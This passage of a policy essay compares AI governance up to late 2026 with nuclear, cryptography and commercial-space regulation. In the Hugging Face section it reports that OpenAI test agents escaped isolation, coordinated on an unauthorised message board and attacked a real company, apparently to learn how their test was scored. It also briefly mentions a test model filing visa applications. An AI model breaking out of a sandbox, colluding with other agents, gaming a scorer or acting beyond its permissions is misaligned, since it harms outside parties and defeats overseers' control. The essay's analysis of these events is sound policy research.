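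The EU planned up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add computing capacity and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). European researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about whether Europe could catch up. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts backed by credible trade threats. Many companies were not waiting for a European alternative. A researcher quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that most put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty.

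Allies therefore had similar worries about dependence to those of 1946, but responded much less strongly. One reason is that the cut-offs of 2026 lasted weeks, while Britain's exclusion from nuclear weapons work lasted about twelve years. Allies also had substitutes. Nobody would have sold Britain a bomb in 1947, but a European company that lost Fable 5 could use another American model or download a Chinese one. A national model would also have fallen behind within months, making it a poor investment unless the government kept paying for successors.

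### Britain could test models but not stop them

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, but gave it no new legal powers.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British law on frontier AI. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily, did not have to report incidents, and could release a model even if government testers thought it unsafe. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Ministers could block the sale of a British AI company under a 2021 law on investment, but they had no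 comparable power over a model's release.

The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator would be able to pause risky training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Those powers would bring Britain close to the licensing model of 1954.

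The government preferred a smaller step, and on October 19 it proposed an AI clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith describes the clause as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes it as a power to gather information after an incident in which people lost control of an AI agent, and says a minister struggled to give an example. Miller's company monitors its own AI agents and he wants tougher rules, so he has some reason to stress the clause's limits. But his narrower reading fits the official aim, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports was to learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations would fill in the details, and Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November.

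Britain did not meet the marker for a licence, because testing was still voluntary.

### A law about products

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is mainly a product-safety law, like the EU's rules on toys and lifts. It excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting order. A developer could reach the EU threshold in 100 days with about 2,900 H100 chips, which would cost about $90 million. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning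 that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

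The Commission had more binding power over frontier models than Britain's security institute, because any company that wanted to sell in the EU's market of about 450 million people had to accept its conditions, wherever the company was based. The British institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, and American officials could ask them not to cooperate. The EU also had a legal reason to treat AI as a product, because regulating the common market is one of its main powers and it has little authority over national security.

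The EU's market power has limits, though. The Commission cannot recall a model that its developer never offers in Europe, and it could not make the US government restore Fable 5. Compared with the United States, companies also delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, according to research by the Centre for the Governance of AI cited by Smith. Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act, so the act probably explains only part of the European delays.

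The EU's rules had some features of a licensing system. Developers had to test their models and submit reports, and the Commission could have a model withdrawn, but developers did not need approval before training or releasing one.

### The Dutch government and Nexperia

Of the American allies, the Netherlands came closest to taking over a technology company in this period, though the company, Nexperia, did not make AI. Nexperia is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law from 1952 that no minister had used before. It let him block or reverse important company decisions. He feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving know-how and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended the executive and put almost all the shares under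 independent management.

China responded by stopping exports of chips from Nexperia's factories there, and carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures remained in place.

The Dutch government acted within days and without passing a new law, so European governments may have more power over technology companies than their AI policies suggest. But the minister was protecting the supply of ordinary chips from a foreign owner, which is weak evidence of how he would have treated a Dutch AI laboratory.

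### Buyers and builders elsewhere

Japan and South Korea passed light AI laws. Japan's law of May 2025 has no penalties. South Korea's took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. South Korea also paid for computing power so that domestic companies could build national models.

India, a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, also subsidised computing power for its developers. Kalash cites reports that the government might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. Such a stake would give the public a share of what its money helped create without the government taking over the company.

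The Gulf states used their wealth to buy computing power. In November 2025 the United States allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had accepted stricter terms in 2009, when they gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. In the AI deal, they promised to guard the technology but did not give up building their own models.

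### Fear, industry and law

Differences in how governments saw the threat explain these policies poorly. British officials were among the most worried. On November 29, 2026, the AI Security Institute warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The next day, Burnham told members of Parliament that attackers appeared to have used AI against the government's benefits department. If fear alone had decided policy, Britain would probably have had a stricter law than the EU, whose act also addresses consumers and fundamental rights.

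Industrial interests explain more of the difference between Britain and the EU. Britain wanted American investment and early access to American models, and a strict law might have put both at risk. The EU had fewer frontier developers to protect, although France and Germany tried in 2023 to spare companies such as France's Mistral from binding rules on general-purpose models.

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, so legislators could add general-purpose models to a bill they were already debating. The British government had a large majority and could have passed a frontier AI law, but chose not to.

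### Summits without inspectors

International control is the marker on which allied governments talked most and agreed to least. If a state refuses the nuclear inspections it has accepted, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council. No AI body had comparable powers:

| Body or agreement | What it does | Difference from IAEA inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) | Governments sign declarations; companies make voluntary promises | Nobody has to admit inspectors |
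| International network of AI institutes (2024) | Members compare methods and run joint tests | Testers have no right of access to models |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI (2024) | Parties must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI | Governments report on themselves |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Experts assess the evidence; governments discuss it | Neither can inspect a model |

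Commitments did not grow steadily stronger from one AI summit to the next. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier AI. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set limits on dangerous capabilities. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, and the discussion shifted towards investment and adoption.

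The Council of Europe treaty is the hardest case to classify, because it is legally binding on states that join it. The EU ratified it in May 2026, according to Stan. Under the criteria used here, a binding treaty without inspection would normally count as "partly". But this treaty excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security work, and does not restrict who can develop or hold a powerful model, so it is closer to a treaty on patients' rights in radiology than to nuclear arms control.

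Burnham wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate what he called a "Manchester Compact", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Developers would report incidents and let independent experts check how they manage risks. That could be a step towards inspection if companies could not refuse the experts. The United States was an obvious obstacle, since President Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

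By early December 2026, governments had not met the marker for international control. The dialogue between the United States and China did not meet it, because neither country had agreed to let the other inspect its AI developers.

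## Does nuclear-style control require a decisive demonstration?

No AI body has inspectors, and no American developer needs a licence. One explanation is that no single public event has proved AI's destructive power beyond dispute, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, relied on a similar idea in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the think tank Chatham House. According to GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, she wrote that international agreement on nuclear technology came "only after the world saw the terrifying power of the new technology". She wanted governments to agree on rules for AI without waiting for a similar event.

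According to this explanation, nuclear-style control cannot come before a demonstration but would follow one. The second claim is weak for international control. The Baruch Plan failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 23 years after Hiroshima.

### A bomb on paper

The British bomb project started from calculations. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940 estimated that a uranium bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and could destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls admitted that their conclusions were "not based on direct experiments", since nobody had built such a bomb, but they drew mostly on well-established physics.

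The memorandum warned that German scientists might have had the same idea, since the relevant theory was already in print, and that a plant to separate the uranium could be small enough to escape notice. No shelter would give effective protection, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one. Separating enough uranium would take at least several months, so the memorandum argued that Britain had to start before it knew whether Germany had a bomb. If that reasoning is right, a government that waits for a demonstration will act too late.

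Frisch and Peierls estimated that the smallest amount of uranium-235 that could explode was about a pound, but a bare sphere needs roughly a hundred times as much. This was their most important number, though they did identify it as the main uncertainty.

The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study the idea of an atomic bomb. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought that a bomb containing 25 lb of uranium-235 could match 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant making enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money, but it recommended going ahead. According to Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*, Churchill approved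 the project after unofficial lobbying, before the official advice reached him.

The British report also changed minds in Washington when a draft arrived in July 1941, four years before the Trinity test. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes this influence to the standing of the scientists behind the draft, whom Roosevelt and his advisers trusted. The British report also reminded them that a large part of a Berlin research institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940.

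A demonstration is one way to convince people who do not trust the experts. Churchill and Roosevelt trusted the experts, and because the atomic bomb project was secret, few others needed convincing.

### War in place of proof

One could reply that the war supplied the urgency. When Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush to speed up the work in October 1941, he approved only research and development, and Bush needed further permission to start production. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* says the effort had "too little money and no deadlines" before Pearl Harbor, but plenty of money and too little time by the spring of 1942.

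When Roosevelt approved the full programme on December 28, 1942, he also had experimental proof that a chain reaction was possible, because scientists in Chicago had run the first reactor on December 2. But the Department of Energy calls his approval "almost inevitable" after many smaller commitments, and concludes that no single decision created the project.

No government at peace has started a bomb programme from nothing on theory alone. The MAUD Committee thought a bomb would be worth building even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be caught without one, but nobody tested that claim in peacetime before Hiroshima. When Britain in 1947 and China in 1955 decided to build a bomb, the United States had already used one. Truman's hydrogen bomb decision comes closest to an exception, because nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb work, but it followed the Soviet atomic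 test and his government already owned the laboratories.

### What Hiroshima changed

Public lawmaking began soon after Hiroshima. By September 7, 1945, Senator McMahon had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945). His more detailed bill followed in December. On October 3, 58 days after Hiroshima, Truman's *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy* (1945) asked for a commission that would take charge of the government's plants and could buy minerals or acquire them compulsorily. Under his plan, it would be illegal to produce atomic materials except on the commission's terms. Truman also proposed international talks, starting with Britain and Canada.

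The explosion was one of several changes. Congress could hardly have debated a law earlier, because most members did not know the project existed. The war had also ended, and the government had to decide what to do with two vast plants. Truman said that his wartime powers had been enough to create the programme, but that many of its staff were now thinking of leaving because they did not know what policy would follow. A demonstration of AI's dangers would come in different circumstances, because the public already knows about the technology and private companies own the data centres.

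Officials had also prepared some of the plans in advance. War Department lawyers worked on legislation in the months before the bombing, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The physicist Niels Bohr made the first proposal for international control in July 1944, and Bush and his colleague James Conant followed in September, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. These ideas got a serious hearing after Hiroshima. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Zaidi and Dafoe write that radical proposals are helped by a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. Both were present in 1945, so the case cannot show whether a demonstration would have been enough without the crisis.

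Before the bomb was used, some of its makers disagreed about what kind of demonstration would help bring it under control. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), Teller declined to join a protest against using the bomb. He wrote that the best hope was to show people that the next war would be fatal, and that for this "actual combat use might even be the best thing". The Franck Report, by another group of project scientists, recommended exploding the bomb over an uninhabited area. According to the CERN Courier, these scientists feared that military use would cost the United States and Britain the moral authority to seek an international agreement. The government used the bomb in combat. People learned the facts, as Teller had hoped, but no agreement on control followed.

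### Other shocks, and one case without a shock

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, harming nobody. Within a year the United States had founded a civilian space agency and a defence research agency, and had begun to spend heavily on science education. These measures were meant to help the country compete and did not restrict American companies.

India's 1974 nuclear test led to restrictions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although the group did not publish its guidelines until 1978. People already knew that atomic bombs worked, but the test revealed a specific gap in the export rules.

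Biologists accepted limits before any disaster had happened. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety conditions for resuming most of the work, and the US government turned these into guidelines the next year. The guidelines bound federally funded researchers, who made up most of the field in the 1970s, but not private companies. Officials relaxed the rules within a few years, when the accidents people had feared did not happen.

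### Four AI events

The table counts government responses made within 90 days of the event becoming public. Even after Hiroshima, Congress took almost a year to pass the atomic-energy law, so the table also counts serious proposals.

| Event | What it showed | What governments did within 90 days | Nuclear in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiroshima,** August 1945, for comparison | One bomb could destroy a city | Truman asked Congress for a commission with control over plants and materials, and proposed international talks | Yes, as a proposal |
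| **ChatGPT,** November 2022 | Anyone could use a machine that wrote fluently | Almost nothing binding | No |
| **DeepSeek R1,** January 2025 | A Chinese company could come close to the best American models and give its weights away | Several countries restricted the app; the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Partly, through control of inputs |
| **Claude Mythos Preview,** April 2026 | A general-purpose model was so good at hacking that its developer withheld it | Washington set up voluntary early access, and briefly required a licence for two later models | Partly, for eighteen days |
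| **The attack on Hugging Face,** July 2026 | AI agents could escape a test and attack a real company together | The United States agreed an incident channel with China, signed a voluntary accord with developers and named a task force | No |

ChatGPT mainly showed that AI was useful. The US standards agency published a risk framework in January 2023, but it was voluntary, and Congress had asked for it long before ChatGPT's release. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 31, four months after the release, and let it return four weeks later. President Biden's order requiring AI developers to report to the government came eleven months after the release.

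DeepSeek R1 caused more alarm, mostly about money and rivalry. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia banned the service from government devices, and South Korea had new downloads of the app suspended. These governments worried mainly that users' data would reach China. Their measures did not restrict the model's weights, so a company in Rome or Seoul could still download the model and run it on its own machines.

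As with Sputnik, a rival's success made the US government want to compete harder. In response to R1, leading members of a House committee on China asked the administration to consider restricting the H20 chip, and it imposed restrictions for three months from April. No comparable restriction on American developers followed. At a summit in Paris three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI.

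### Mythos Preview and its selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic said the model outperformed people on some cybersecurity tasks and offered to help the US government defend against the risks of such models. The article argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

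Officials took Mythos seriously. According to the article, it was the main reason a dialogue with China on frontier AI came up at a summit in Beijing in mid-May. By early June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the public saw no damage, and because Anthropic had held the model back, most outsiders had to take the company's word for what it could do. In that respect Mythos was closer to the MAUD report than to Hiroshima, since a small group of experts persuaded officials of a danger that few other people could check.

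### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

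METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

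The US government announced the incident channel with China 71 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, signed the White House Accord after 75 days and named the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force after 80. Britain proposed a power to investigate such incidents after 95 days, just outside the limit. The attack was probably not the only cause, because other incidents had come to light by then. Stan reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

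*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author had believed that politicians would "come down hard" on the companies once the danger became real, and still thought that the attack might provoke this. By early December 2026, the attack had led to investigations and voluntary commitments, but no American licensing law.

### Too small, too deniable, or somebody's fault?

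The simplest reading is that none of these events was large enough. Nobody can rule this out, because no AI incident had killed thousands of people or destroyed a city. But the strength of the response does not match the size of the public harm. Compulsory measures followed both R1, which injured nobody, and Mythos Preview, which had no known victims. The Hugging Face attack hit a real company, yet the American response was mostly voluntary. Anyone who favours this reading should say in advance how much harm would be enough, since otherwise they can raise the threshold after each incident.

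Another reading is that the harm was too diffuse and too easy to deny. Hiroshima had one cause and visible victims. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the reported bypass was serious. This reading explains the confusion of June 2026 better than the months after July, because OpenAI identified its own agents within days and outside investigators published details. Still, critics of AI could call the attack a loss of control, while defenders could call it a badly secured test.

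The remaining possibility is that governments responded to the companies rather than the technology. The Super Intelligence Force's warnings were about how companies behaved, and the June export order applied to a single developer. The same thing happened after an internet worm released in 1988 spread much further than its author intended. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts that the worm led to the first computer emergency response team. Prosecutors convicted the worm's author, but nobody needed a licence to write network software afterwards. When a private company or person is at fault, officials can use the laws they already have. The US government had built the atomic bomb itself, so in 1945 there was no company to punish.

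This last reading fits the American record best so far, although four events are very few and Washington's policy also changed for reasons unrelated to them. Future incidents could separate the three:

| Future event | If size matters most | If proof matters most | If officials treat it as a company's fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harm, clearly traced to a model | Weak response | Controls on all developers | Penalties for one company |
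| Great harm, disputed cause | Controls on all developers | Weak response | A long argument over who is liable |
| Great harm, clearly traced to a model | Controls on all developers | Controls on all developers | Severe penalties for one company, while its competitors carry on |

The Hugging Face attack belongs in the top row, and the weak response to it counts against the idea that only proof was missing. An event in the bottom row would be most informative. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, patients died, and the developer's own logs proved the cause, a law requiring every developer to get permission before training would support the demonstration hypothesis. Fines and prosecutions for that developer alone would count strongly against it.

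The Cairo Review predicted that further incidents would end the uncertainty over who may block a model's release. Government documents could provide evidence sooner. The Super Intelligence Force's papers might show whether officials rejected licensing because the danger seemed unproven, or because they feared falling behind China even if the danger was real. In the second case, a larger disaster might not change their minds.

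## Do cryptography and commercial space fit better than nuclear technology?

The American government also controlled satellites and cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to outsiders, for security reasons, and it did so without an event like Hiroshima coming first. Private developers later took over much of the work in both fields. Officials lost most of their power over cryptography but kept strict control over space companies.

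### The letter of 1977

For most of its history, cryptography belonged to governments and armies. The NSA was so secret that the government did not acknowledge it in its official manual until 1962, ten years after the agency's founding. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had no access to classified work, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. According to a later internal NSA history, the agency had regarded the technique as classified.

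In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers shortly before a symposium where researchers were to present work on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be prosecuted under the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them in any court case. Nobody was prosecuted, and a Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

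The agency itself had made a similar claim that April. Two of its officials told the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked and found no such directive for research. The officials said they "would have to get a law passed", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

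In 1978 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, indicated to the journal *Science* that he would like powers similar to those of the Atomic Energy Commission, which could classify any American's work. He reasoned that academics would rediscover some of the agency's ways of breaking codes, and that foreign governments would then improve their own codes. Inman apparently tried to have a bill drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, which the NSA's own history called "dead on arrival", according to a Stanford Magazine article quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). A House committee concluded in 1980 that there was "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were secret from birth.

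Officials sought nuclear-style secrecy for a second technology but failed to get it, even though only a few dozen people did research in the field.

### Forty-six papers

A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. Authors who disagreed with the agency's advice could appeal to a five-member committee, but they were free to ignore both the advice and the committee's decision.

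By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system. It raised concerns about two, and settled both cases with the authors. George Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The government had briefly put one of his own inventions under a secrecy order. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might reach print without review.

The NSA also tried to gain influence through funding. In 1980 Inman offered to fund research that Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, had asked the National Science Foundation to support. Adleman did not want the NSA's money, because he thought the agency might cut him off if he refused to let it classify his results. The foundation funded him, but he had to report anything that might need classification and then wait up to 60 days before publishing it.

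Wallerstein doubted that voluntary review would suit other sciences. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood their work because it used cryptography itself. AI research as a whole is far too large for voluntary review. But the narrower work that reportedly worried the NSA in December 2026 came from two companies, so a similar review might be practical there.

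### Encryption as a weapon

Export law gave the government more power than it had over research. Before 1996 the munitions list, which names the military goods that need a State Department licence, included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

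2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

A computer that tested a million keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 13 days and every 56-bit key in about 2,300 years. American companies could therefore sell foreigners a version of their encryption that a spy agency could break easily, much as Nvidia later sold China chips just below the legal limit.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme for secure telephones that would use the Clipper chip. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in with legal authorisation. The public strongly opposed the plan, and the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the part of the design that gave the police access. According to the digital-rights group EFF,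 the proposal was dead by 1996.

By then a free alternative was in wide use. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a program that encrypts email, in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and convicting him would not have retrieved them. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list that November. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. But the accompanying order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), kept strict controls. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security even if foreigners already sold comparable products. Officials could consider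 foreign competition when deciding on a licence, but they did not have to.

### Snuffle in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a short encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export both the program and the academic paper describing it. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper was exempt.

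Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting a program online counted as an export if foreigners could download it. The same source code (the program's text as a person writes it) needed no licence when printed in a book. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code as mathematicians do in equations, so the rules forced scientists to get permission to speak. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and barred court review.

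The court withdrew the ruling that September to hear the case again, and the government changed the rules before the new hearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein finally lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue. But another appeals court held in April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

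These cases would give an AI company limited help. The judges in Bernstein's case left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Model weights are closer to object code than to source code, because people do not write or read them to exchange ideas. A company that wanted to publish its training code or a paper on its methods would have a stronger claim.

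### What broke the controls?

On January 14, 2000, the US government lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals after a technical review, except in seven countries that the government accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers who gave away their source code only had to send officials a copy or a web address.

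The Bernstein ruling probably explains the lenient terms for free source code, but not why the government also freed finished commercial products, which the case did not cover.

Foreign competition is a better explanation for that. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The paper also quotes a government advisory panel, which said that the German company Brokat had won half of the European market for internet banking because it offered stronger encryption than exported American browsers could legally contain. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group with an interest in a high count, paid for part of the survey. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software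 still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than their labels claimed.

That competition mattered because online banks and shops needed encryption to operate. The controls were therefore costing American companies sales in a fast-growing market. Wallerstein had noted in 1982 that too much secrecy could harm national security, since businesses needed good encryption to protect against fraud and sabotage. Companies could make the same argument about an AI model that finds security flaws, because defenders want it as much as attackers do.

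The government kept some control over encryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) still required a 30-day review before companies could export strong mass-market encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described secret NSA efforts to weaken commercial encryption and win companies' cooperation, so officials had kept seeking informal influence after losing most of their legal control.

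### Licences for private satellites

Unlike cryptography, commercial space stayed under government licensing, because a satellite can't be distributed online. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a private company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to photograph the Earth from orbit, and it must operate in a way that protects national security. Rocket companies have needed a separate launch licence since 1984.

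In 1994 President Clinton agreed to license satellites that took much sharper pictures than companies could sell before. In return, the government could order an operator to temporarily stop taking or selling images of a place, a power known as shutter control. As of 2020, the government was not known to have formally used this power. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to the best commercial satellite's images of the country for about $1.9 million a month. Paying for the images avoided a lawsuit over press freedom and kept the company willing to cooperate.

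Export controls on satellites became stricter just as those on encryption were loosening. Clinton had moved commercial communications satellites off the munitions list in 1996. But congressional investigators concluded that two American manufacturers, while looking into failed launches, had helped Chinese engineers make their rockets more reliable. Rockets and ballistic missiles use much the same technology, so Congress put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999. European manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts. Congress allowed satellites to come off the list again in January 2013, and most commercial ones did in 2014, although the ban on exporting them to China remained.

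Commercial pressure moved encryption from the munitions list to nearly free export in little more than three years, but the same pressure took about fifteen years to loosen export controls on satellites. Few companies can build a satellite, and every satellite has to pass through a factory and a launch site where officials can check its paperwork.

In 2020 the Commerce Department began to base its conditions for imaging satellites on what was already for sale:

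| What the satellite can offer | Treatment under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|
| Images that foreign companies already sell | A licence with few conditions, and no shutter control |
| Images that only other American companies sell | A licence with shutter control |
| Images that nobody sells yet | The same, plus temporary limits that expire within three years at most |

Clinton told officials in 1996 that they could disregard foreign competition in encryption. The 2020 space rules made foreign competition the main test, on the reasoning that an order to one American company achieves little if the customer can buy the same satellite image in Europe.

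### The government as anchor customer

The state also held on to the space industry by paying for it. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to bankruptcy, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX owned its rockets and could sell launches to others, unlike DuPont at Hanford. By 2025 the company depended far less on NASA. Elon Musk expected revenue of about $15.5 billion that year, with about $1.1 billion from the agency:

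$1.1 billion ÷ $15.5 billion ≈ 7%

Military contracts came on top of that, but most of the money now came from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

Imaging companies stayed more dependent on the government. In 2010 an intelligence agency promised DigitalGlobe and GeoEye a total of about $7.3 billion over ten years. Two years later the agency cut GeoEye's funding, and DigitalGlobe bought the company. A big customer can also control who else gets the product. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the American government had paid for, then restored it within days.

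No leading AI developer was so dependent on Washington in 2026.

### The precedents side by side

The table shows how each technology scores on the criteria for the seven markers. The cryptography scores are for the years when the government tried hardest to control private work.

| Marker | Nuclear, 1946 law | Nuclear, 1954 law | Cryptography, 1977–1996 | Commercial space, early 2020s | Frontier AI in the US, 2020–2026 |
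|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public ownership** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| **Secrecy imposed by law** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| **A licence to build or release** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| **Controlled inputs** | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| **Controlled transfer of know-how** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **The state as founder and main customer** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
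| **International control** | No | Yes, from 1970 | No | Partly | No |

AI differs from all the precedents on the first two markers. The government ran codebreaking centres and spy satellites as advanced as anything privately owned, but it is not known to have had anything comparable in AI. Officials put secrecy orders on particular encryption devices and can restrict a satellite company's images, but no equivalent order against an AI company's research is known.

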